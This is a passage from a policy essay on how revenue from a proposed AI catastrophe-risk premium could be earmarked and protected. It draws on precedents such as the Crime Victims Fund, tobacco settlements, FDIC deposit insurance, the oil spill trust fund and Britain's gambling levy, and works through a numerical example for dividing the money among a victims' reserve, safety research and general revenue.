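Congress could use the same trick on an AI research fund that received more than it could use. In the earlier example, the best research budget was $400 million a year, and premiums brought in $1.75 billion. If a law reserved all the premiums for research, the fund would have $13.5 billion left over after ten years. Congress could then limit its spending to $400 million and count more than $13 billion as savings. If the law let the agency spend only $400 million a year, Congress could never count more than that as savings. A compensation fund would probably be safer than an overfunded research budget, because it could pay only catastrophe claims and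 would have little planned spending to block.

### Tobacco money and 911 fees

The Crime Victims Fund also lost money outright. Congress cancelled $1.5 billion of its balance in a 2015 budget law. From 2016 to 2022, it transferred another $3.1 billion to the Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women, for purposes outside the law that created the fund. That office's grants also help victims of crime, so this was a milder diversion than spending the money on something unrelated. The total of $4.6 billion is more than the fund held in September 2025.

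US states have used most of their tobacco settlement money for things other than preventing smoking. In 1998, the largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Gross and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2002 that the average state had put only 6 per cent of its 2001 payments into tobacco control. The share seems to have stayed low. For 2024, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids put prevention spending at under 3 per cent of states' tobacco revenue, although that revenue included tobacco taxes as well as settlement payments.

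The states didn't break the agreement, because it never required them to spend the money on prevention, though many people had expected them to. Revenue from an AI premium could easily be spent on other things too if lawmakers spoke of funding safety research but the law didn't reserve money for it.

A legal restriction doesn't always work either. States charge phone customers a monthly fee to pay for 911 emergency calls, and some have spent part of it on other things. Congress made states that do this ineligible for federal 911 grants, but the Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly named New York and New Jersey in its reports on diverted fees. A state will accept the penalty if it can divert more than it would lose in grants. The vaccine fund's cut-off clause would cause a much larger loss, but it would hurt claimants most.

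*The broken bridge of public finance* argues that earmarks often disguise spending on unrelated programmes. Its main example is taxes on sugary drinks. It cites a 2018 news report that most of Philadelphia's soda tax revenue was being held in the general fund instead of funding the nursery education, community schools and parks it was meant for.

### How much earmarked money adds

Even if every earmarked dollar reaches its purpose, total spending on that purpose may not rise, because the legislature can cut other funding for it, as Congress did with Superfund. Economists call this fungibility. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have spent without the earmark.

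Crowley and Hoffer (2012), in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, looked for it in 49 US states in 1988, 1993 and 2005. They estimated how spending on education, local government and highways changed with each dollar that states earmarked from a particular tax. They allowed for differences in income, population, federal grants and the governor's party. Of the 15 earmarks they tested, 8 had no detectable effect on the intended purpose, and 2 seemed to reduce spending on it. Some of their estimates are below, with the usual 95 per cent ranges worked out from their standard errors:

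| Earmark | Change in spending on the purpose, per dollar | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax for education | $0.56 | $0.39 to $0.74 |
| Sales tax for education | $0.23 | −$0.09 to $0.56 |
| Sales tax for local government | $0.83 | $0.21 to $1.45 |
| Petrol tax for highways | $0.26 | −$0.13 to $0.65 |
| Alcohol tax for education | $15.27 | $6.17 to $24.37 |

"No detectable effect" does not mean that there was no effect. The petrol tax result is consistent with no extra highway spending, but also with an extra 65 cents per dollar. The alcohol result is hard to believe, since a small tax is unlikely to make a state spend 15 times as much on schools as the tax raises. States that reserve alcohol taxes for schools probably differ from other states in ways that the study did not account for, and the same problem could affect the other estimates.

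A dollar that isn't earmarked also pays for some education. Crowley and Hoffer found that a dollar from other state revenue raised education spending by about 30 cents. A dollar of earmarked income tax therefore raised education spending by only about 26 cents more than a dollar of other revenue did.

Studies of state lotteries make this comparison more directly. According to Crowley and Hoffer's summary, William Evans and Ping Zhang found that in 16 states that reserve lottery profits for schools, an extra dollar of profit raised school spending by 60 to 80 cents. That was 20 to 30 cents more than in states without an earmark. Neva Novarro put the difference at 36 cents. These are probably the most useful estimates for the AI premium, because they compare the same kind of revenue with and without an earmark. But states that reserve lottery money for schools may already have been keener on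 school spending.

Other studies reached different results. Richard Dye and Therese McGuire found very limited effects for education, highways and local government. Todd Nesbit and Steven Kraft found that a dollar reserved for highways raised highway spending by about a dollar.

If the lottery results carried over, reserving $400 million of premiums for AI safety research would raise spending on that research by $80 million to $144 million more than putting the same money into general revenue would. The effect could well be larger at first, because legislatures can withdraw only what they already spend. States spend heavily on schools, and Superfund received more than $1 billion a year in general funding that Congress could cut. If Congress had been spending only $100 million a year on AI safety, it could withdraw no more than that, so the $400 million would add at least $300 million. Later,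 however, Congress might use the premium as a reason to refuse increases it would otherwise have approved.

A law can try to prevent this by requiring governments to keep up their own spending. States that receive compensation grants from the Crime Victims Fund must certify that the money won't replace their own, but that is hard to check. The grant formula probably does more to discourage cuts, because it gives each state 75 per cent of what the state itself paid victims the year before. A state that cuts its own payments by $1 million loses $750,000 of its next grant. Congress could use such a formula if states or universities ran AI research programmes, but nobody could impose one on Congress's own spending.

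### What would protect the money

*Spending authority without a yearly vote.* If a law lets an agency spend premium revenue every year, grants continue even when Congress can't agree on a budget. Congress can still vote to limit the spending, as it has with the Crime Victims Fund. The drawback is that nobody has to review each year whether the programme still deserves its money, which matters in a field where research priorities change quickly. A fixed sum limits the unspent balance, but Congress would have to pass a new law if good projects needed more.

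A contract that courts will enforce is good protection for someone who mainly wants money. The nuclear plants' contracts got them compensation but didn't get the waste moved. Developers could sue if the government refused to honour the indemnity, and the law could give victims a right to sue as well. Neither right would require a fund. Researchers could get some protection from five-year grants that the agency commits in full at the start, because a later spending limit would then affect only new grants. But federal agencies usually keep the right to end a grant early, and giving up that right would force the government to keep paying for work that had become useless.

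An independent trustee could hold AI premiums outside the Treasury. Similarly, US nuclear plant owners must save for dismantling their reactors, usually in trusts they don't control. The Treasury couldn't spend premiums held this way, and diverting them would require a more visible step than a line in a spending bill. Earth Track thought the nuclear industry could reasonably have asked to pay into an escrow account until the government made progress on nuclear waste.

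Outside custody suits a compensation fund better than a research budget, which should spend its money promptly. It forces the Treasury to borrow from the public whatever it can no longer borrow from the fund. The trustees need oversight too. An inspector general's assessment found that the nuclear regulator could improve its monitoring of the dismantling trusts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025). The government can also reverse the arrangement, as the Federal Communications Commission did in 2018 when it moved the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet access, from a private bank to the Treasury.

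*Independent boards.* A board whose members serve fixed terms can stop a minister from giving grants to political allies or cancelling an unwelcome study, but it can't make Congress provide the money. It would offer much less protection if the president could dismiss its members at will. A board of safety researchers might also keep funding its own field after the best projects had run out, and voters would find it hard to remove them.

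*Expiry dates.* An expiry date would have forced Congress to reconsider the nuclear waste fee long before a court did. But expiry dates also make long projects harder to plan, and Superfund's taxes lapsed for 26 years because Congress did not renew them. An AI law could avoid such a lapse by letting the earmark expire while the premium continued. If Congress failed to renew the earmark after ten years, the money would go to general revenue and developers would still pay for the risk they created.

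For research, the most useful combination is probably a fixed yearly sum, authority to spend it without another vote, and an expiry date that applies only to the earmark. A determined Congress could still redirect the money, but it would be less tempted to because little would be left unspent.

### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. In *CFPB v. CFSA* (2024), lenders argued that the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau broke this rule. Each year, without a new vote by Congress, the Bureau takes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whatever its director considers reasonably necessary, up to a legal limit.

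The Supreme Court ruled for the Bureau by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from a specified source for designated purposes. The law doesn't have to set an exact amount or expire after a year.

A law that let an agency spend up to $400 million of premiums a year on AI safety research would easily meet that test. So would standing authority to pay victims from a compensation fund. But the ruling allows Congress to provide money this way without obliging it to continue. In 2025, Congress cut the Bureau's funding limit from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's past expenses.

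*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) dealt with how an agency raises money. Phone companies must pay into the Universal Service Fund at a rate the Federal Communications Commission sets every three months. The challengers argued that Congress had handed over its power to tax, because the law contains no maximum rate or amount. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that Congress must give an agency a general policy to follow and set boundaries on its power, and that the same test applies to taxes as to other powers. The law told the Commission to collect enough for the programmes it described, and the Court read this as also barring the Commission from collecting more than those programmes needed.

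Congress could therefore probably let an agency set the AI premium without writing the amount into law, but the ceiling would have to work differently from the one for phone companies. Phone companies pay what the subsidies cost, but an AI premium set to cover the cost of research would not match the expected harm. Congress should instead require the agency to charge the expected harm and no more, and specify which harms count.

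Even that instruction might leave the agency with too much freedom, because experts disagree so widely. If their estimates of a developer's yearly risk ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the premium for a $500 billion loss could be anything from $5 million to $5 billion. Developers would say that such a wide range did not limit the agency at all. They could also point to the nuclear waste case, where the government lost its fee because the range of estimates was enormous. The law could reduce both risks by fixing the method in advance, for example by requiring the agency to use the median answer from Trout's expert survey. Congress could also cap the premium, though too low a cap would weaken the incentive for the riskiest developers.

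The challengers also objected that a private company helps run the Universal Service Fund and projects how much money it will need. The Court allowed this arrangement because the company only advises the Commission, which makes the decisions. Trout's survey would probably be lawful on the same basis if the agency reviewed the results and adopted the premium itself. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, warned separately that giving such powers to agencies independent of the president raises further constitutional problems. Having an ordinary department set the premium would therefore be legally safer, even if an independent board chose the research projects.

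## Could one premium serve several purposes?

One premium could pay for several things, as long as Congress sets it by the expected harm and only then divides the money. The economist Jan Tinbergen argued in the 1950s that a government needs at least as many separate tools as it has goals. The size of the premium is one tool, meant to make developers careful, and the division of the revenue is another. Congress would confuse the two if it raised the premium to cover a shortfall in, say, a jobs programme.

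A jobs programme would probably compete for the money. Most of the recent American plans for taxing AI would use the revenue to support people who lose work or to give the public a share of AI's profits.

### What other AI taxes would pay for

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. Under the bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half of the company. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's value on cash payments to the public, or on health care, education, housing and the environment. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the cash payments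 would start at more than $1,000 a person.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* pointed out that the bill doesn't explain how the fund could pay out 5 per cent a year without selling its shares. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 per cent of their value, a $7 trillion fund would receive $70 billion a year, a fifth of what it was meant to distribute.

In August, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues proposed taxing tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. A large AI company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever was more, and these rates would rise with unemployment above 5 per cent (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in building, child care and care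 for the elderly (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). All of the tax would go into a trust fund, and up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

Anthropic has also discussed taxes on its own industry. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed taxes on tokens and computing power among ideas worth studying, without endorsing them. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) set out responses to unemployment of about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and an unprecedented level, and called for new tax revenue only in the last case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from the use of models.

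Researchers, too, have focused mostly on economic harm. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue that AI safety researchers have worked mainly on dangerous capabilities and neglected the possibility that automation will deplete government revenue. They propose a surcharge on tokens sold to final consumers. Each country would tax the tokens used there, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

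In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share the gains and to pay for oversight. Catastrophic risk is one of the eight kinds of harm they examine. They suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the dangers of very large models, but acknowledge that this wouldn't put a price on any particular danger. A careful developer with large profits would pay more than a reckless one that was losing money.

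Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes two other plans, which would tax data centres. Senator Ron Wyden's staff asked the public how to use the revenue from his plan, though he wants to give priority to people harmed by AI's effect on the economy. Representative Andrea Salinas expects hers to raise $1.76 billion a year.

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the tax is based on | Use of the money |
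|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI revenue | Half of the company's shares | Cash payments and public services |
| Casar bill | Large AI companies | Tokens or revenue | Public jobs and training |
| Wyden draft | Data centre operators | Revenue | Undecided, with displaced workers a priority |
| Salinas bill | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, waste sites and infrastructure |
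| Anthropic, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Income for people without work |
| Irwin and colleagues | Companies selling AI to consumers | Tokens | Replacing lost tax revenue and easing economic harm |
| Faivre and Cen | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Compensation, public services or oversight |

Five of the seven deal mainly with lost work, lost income or a public share in AI's profits. Only Faivre and Cen consider a tax aimed at catastrophic risk, and none of the seven would save money for the victims of a catastrophe. Anthropic and Sanders would use taxes for the economic effects and address catastrophe in other ways. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, and Sanders would have the fund's managers use their votes in each company to promote public safety.

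### Why displaced workers need a different tax

If Congress also charged a premium, supporters of the jobs plans would probably ask for some of the money. They would have a clear advantage because people who have lost their jobs can vote and complain now, while the future victims of a catastrophe don't yet know they will be victims.

The premium would do little for workers replaced by AI. Revenue of $2.5 billion would come to about $7 for each person in the United States. It would also fall as developers became safer, even if their models were replacing workers faster. The Casar bill avoids this problem by raising its rates when unemployment rises. If a jobs programme depended on the premium, its supporters would also have a reason to resist lower estimates of catastrophe risk.

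Developers could pay both the tax and the premium. At its early 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would pay almost $1 billion a year under a 3 per cent revenue tax. Adding the $0.5 billion premium from the invented example would bring the total to about 4.5 per cent of its revenue. The tax would leave the premium's incentive to reduce the chance of a catastrophe almost intact, because the tax bill wouldn't depend on that chance.

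If the Sanders plan gave the government half of a developer, the public would in effect bear half of each premium through its shares. A company trying to keep its total costs low would still choose the same level of care, because the public would bear half the cost of that care as well. However, the Sanders fund would be a poor place to keep money for victims, because it would hold mainly AI shares. The bill also forbids spending the fund's money for the benefit of an insolvent AI company, and a court might decide that this rules out paying the damages a bankrupt developer owes.

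Oversight is a better candidate for a share of the premium, because somebody has to estimate the risks before the government can charge for them. Faivre and Cen report that the US standards agency received at least $55 million for AI research in its 2026 budget, including up to $10 million for the government's centre for testing AI models. The whole $55 million would be about 2 per cent of the premiums. Tobacco provides a precedent, as fees from the industry help pay for its federal regulator.

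### How bank insurance sets a target

The revenue from the premium would still have to be divided among its purposes. Three existing schemes use different rules for this, and US deposit insurance has the clearest rule for when a reserve is large enough.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays depositors up to $250,000 each when a bank fails. Banks pay for this, and riskier banks pay more. A bank's rate depends on its examiners' ratings and on measures of its financial health. For large banks, the rate can range from about 2.5 to 42 cents a year for every $100 of assets funded by deposits and other borrowing.

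The FDIC must by law hold a reserve of at least 1.35 per cent of insured deposits, and its longer-term target is 2 per cent. In mid-2025 it held about $145 billion, just above the minimum. The FDIC chose 2 per cent by working out how large the fund would have needed to be to avoid running out in the banking crises of the 1980s and 2008. An AI reserve has no past crises to test it against, so Congress would have to base the target on what the reserve is for.

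The FDIC's history also shows the risk of halting charges once a reserve reaches its target. For about a decade up to 2006, the law stopped the FDIC from charging most healthy banks while the reserve was above 1.25 per cent, and more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. Banks then began to fail in large numbers, and by the end of 2009 the fund was about $21 billion in deficit. The FDIC made banks pay three years of charges in advance, which raised about $46 billion. It could do this because thousands of banks had survived, whereas four surviving AI developers would be a much weaker source of emergency money.

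A payment holiday would do more damage in the AI scheme, because the premium makes developers careful. Suppose 60 per cent of each premium went to a reserve, and Congress stopped collecting that part once the reserve was full. Each developer would pay only 40 per cent of the expected harm. It would cut its spending on care from $500 million to about $316 million a year, and its yearly risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 632. When the reserve is full, the government should keep collecting the full premium and spend the reserve's share on something else.

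### One oil tax with three uses

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays to clean up spills, compensates people who have lost property or income, and supports research. Congress created it in 1986 but didn't authorize its use until 1990, after the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska. Its main source of money has been a tax on oil, which was 9 cents a barrel in 2025.

Congress controls how easily each purpose can draw on the fund, rather than fixing each one's share of the tax. Without a new vote, the Coast Guard can use $50 million a year for emergencies and the fund can pay approved claims. Research and the agencies' running costs need a yearly appropriation. A fisherman with a valid claim therefore doesn't have to wait for Congress to pass a budget, but researchers do. Payment without a vote suits claims because nobody can predict when a spill will happen. Yearly appropriations give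 researchers less certainty, but they let Congress stop paying for work that has lost its value.

The fund then tries to recover what it has spent from whoever spilled the oil. It needs this recovery to give oil companies an incentive to prevent spills, because they pay the same tax of 9 cents a barrel whether their tankers are sound or leaking.

The tax has not been reliable. It lapsed from the end of 1994 until April 2006 and again for all of 2019. It was due to expire again on 31 December 2025, and it is unclear whether Congress has renewed it. During earlier gaps, the fund relied on its balance, interest and money recovered from polluters.

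Here too, Congress set a target. When it revived the tax in 2006, collection was supposed to stop once the fund held $2.7 billion, but Congress dropped that limit in 2008. Two years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused a spill that BP said had cost it about $65 billion, roughly 24 times the old target. At the time, the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on any one spill. Most victims got their money because BP was rich enough to pay, which a bankrupt AI developer would not be.

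### Fixed shares of a gambling levy

Great Britain has charged gambling companies a compulsory levy since April 2025. Half of the money goes to treating people harmed by gambling, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. Companies pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings. Most online companies pay the top rate, and lotteries are among those paying the lowest. The rates roughly follow the danger of each kind of gambling, but an online casino can't lower its rate by protecting its customers better.

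The levy replaced voluntary donations. Companies had decided how much to give and to which organizations, so researchers depended on the industry they were studying. Now the health service runs the treatment programme, and a public research body distributes the research money. A compulsory premium would likewise make AI safety researchers less dependent on developers' grants.

Fixed shares are easy to understand, and no recipient can take another's money without a change in the rules. But they make each budget rise and fall with total receipts. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, which would give research £20 million. Receipts in the first year appear to have been closer to £120 million. If so, research would get £24 million, whether or not researchers had good proposals for the extra £4 million. A fall in gambling would cut the treatment budget, even though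 people who already had a problem would still need help.

This drawback would be worse for an AI premium. A fixed percentage would cut the research budget whenever successful research lowered the premium.

### A rule for the five developers

The government in the invented example collects $2.5 billion a year. Suppose Congress divides it like this:

| Use | Until the reserve is full | Afterwards |
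|---|---|---|
| Reserve for victims | $1.5 billion | None |
| Safety research | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| General revenue | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

The reserve stops growing when it reaches $20 billion, after about 13 years if the money earns no return. There is about a 94 per cent chance that no catastrophe happens before then. The reserve is meant for emergency payments and smaller disasters, since a fund large enough to cover a whole catastrophe would cost too much. With $20 billion, the government could send $10,000 to each of two million households while Congress worked out how to pay for the rest. Research gets slightly more than the $400 million that was best in the earlier example.

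Once the reserve is full, developers still pay the whole premium, but the reserve's share goes to general revenue. If the government spends some of the reserve, deposits start again. As with the oil spill fund, payments to victims don't need a new vote. General revenue covers the running costs of the agency that sets the premium, so its staff gain nothing by estimating a higher risk. Congress would have to raise the dollar amounts in line with prices, or inflation would reduce their real value, as it did with the vaccine awards.

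The rule also has to specify which purpose is funded first when revenue changes. Research should come first, because no one is obliged to fund it, while the government owes victims the same amount however little it has saved. Three-quarters of the remaining money goes to the reserve and a quarter to general revenue, which gives the amounts in the table when premiums raise $2.5 billion.

Suppose one of the developers causes the $500 billion catastrophe at the end of the fourth year. The reserve holds only $6 billion, so the Treasury has to pay the other $494 billion. If Congress had saved every premium, the reserve would have held $10 billion. Dividing the money has therefore reduced the reserve by $4 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of the loss.

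The rule works much better for a $10 billion loss in the same year. The reserve pays $6 billion and borrows $4 billion from the Treasury. At 2 per cent interest, the reserve can repay the debt from its $1.5 billion a year in just under three years and then start saving again.

Congress would need to limit that borrowing, since the reserve could never repay $494 billion. The law could let the reserve borrow what it could repay within ten years, about $13 billion, and treat anything more as ordinary government spending. Congress might also be tempted to give the research money to victims after a catastrophe. A year's research budget would cover 0.1 per cent of the loss, and the country would badly need that research to find out what had gone wrong.

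Suppose that after five years a discovery halves the expected harm, and revenue drops to $1.25 billion. Research still gets $0.5 billion, but the reserve's share falls to about $0.56 billion and general revenue's to $0.19 billion. The reserve, which already holds $7.5 billion, needs another 22 years to reach $20 billion. With the risk halved, there is only about a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe during that time. If Congress had used fixed percentages, as the gambling levy does, the reserve would fill in about 17 more years, but research would have lost half its budget.

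If revenue fell to $0.5 billion, all of it would go to research. Congress should then review the research budget, because further research could save at most another $0.5 billion a year, though some spending might still be worthwhile to keep the risk from rising again. The rule handles a growing risk more easily. If revenue doubled to $5 billion, the reserve would get almost $3.4 billion a year and could fill from empty in about six years, while research would stay at $0.5 billion until Congress decided that it could use more.

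A new government could undo the whole arrangement. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax and spending laws by a simple majority, without the larger majority that most bills need in the Senate. They count this as an advantage when creating an AI tax, but it also makes the tax easier to repeal.

The damage would depend on what the new government changed. Suppose it takes office in the ninth year, when the reserve holds $12 billion, and moves the reserve's share to a jobs programme. Victims of a later catastrophe might wait longer for their first payments, but the government would still owe them the full damages, and developers would still pay the full premium. Ending the research programme would do more harm. If the agency had been awarding $0.5 billion of five-year grants each year and had committed each grant in full at the start, about $1 billion of research would continue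 over the next four years. That would give a later Congress some time to restore the research programme before all the researchers left.

The worst change would be to cut the premium but keep the indemnity. Sending part of the premium to general revenue gives the Treasury a reason to object, but not a very strong one, since even $2 billion is less than a thousandth of federal spending. A rule that repealing the premium also ends the indemnity would probably protect the public better, because developers would then lose their indemnity if the premium were repealed.
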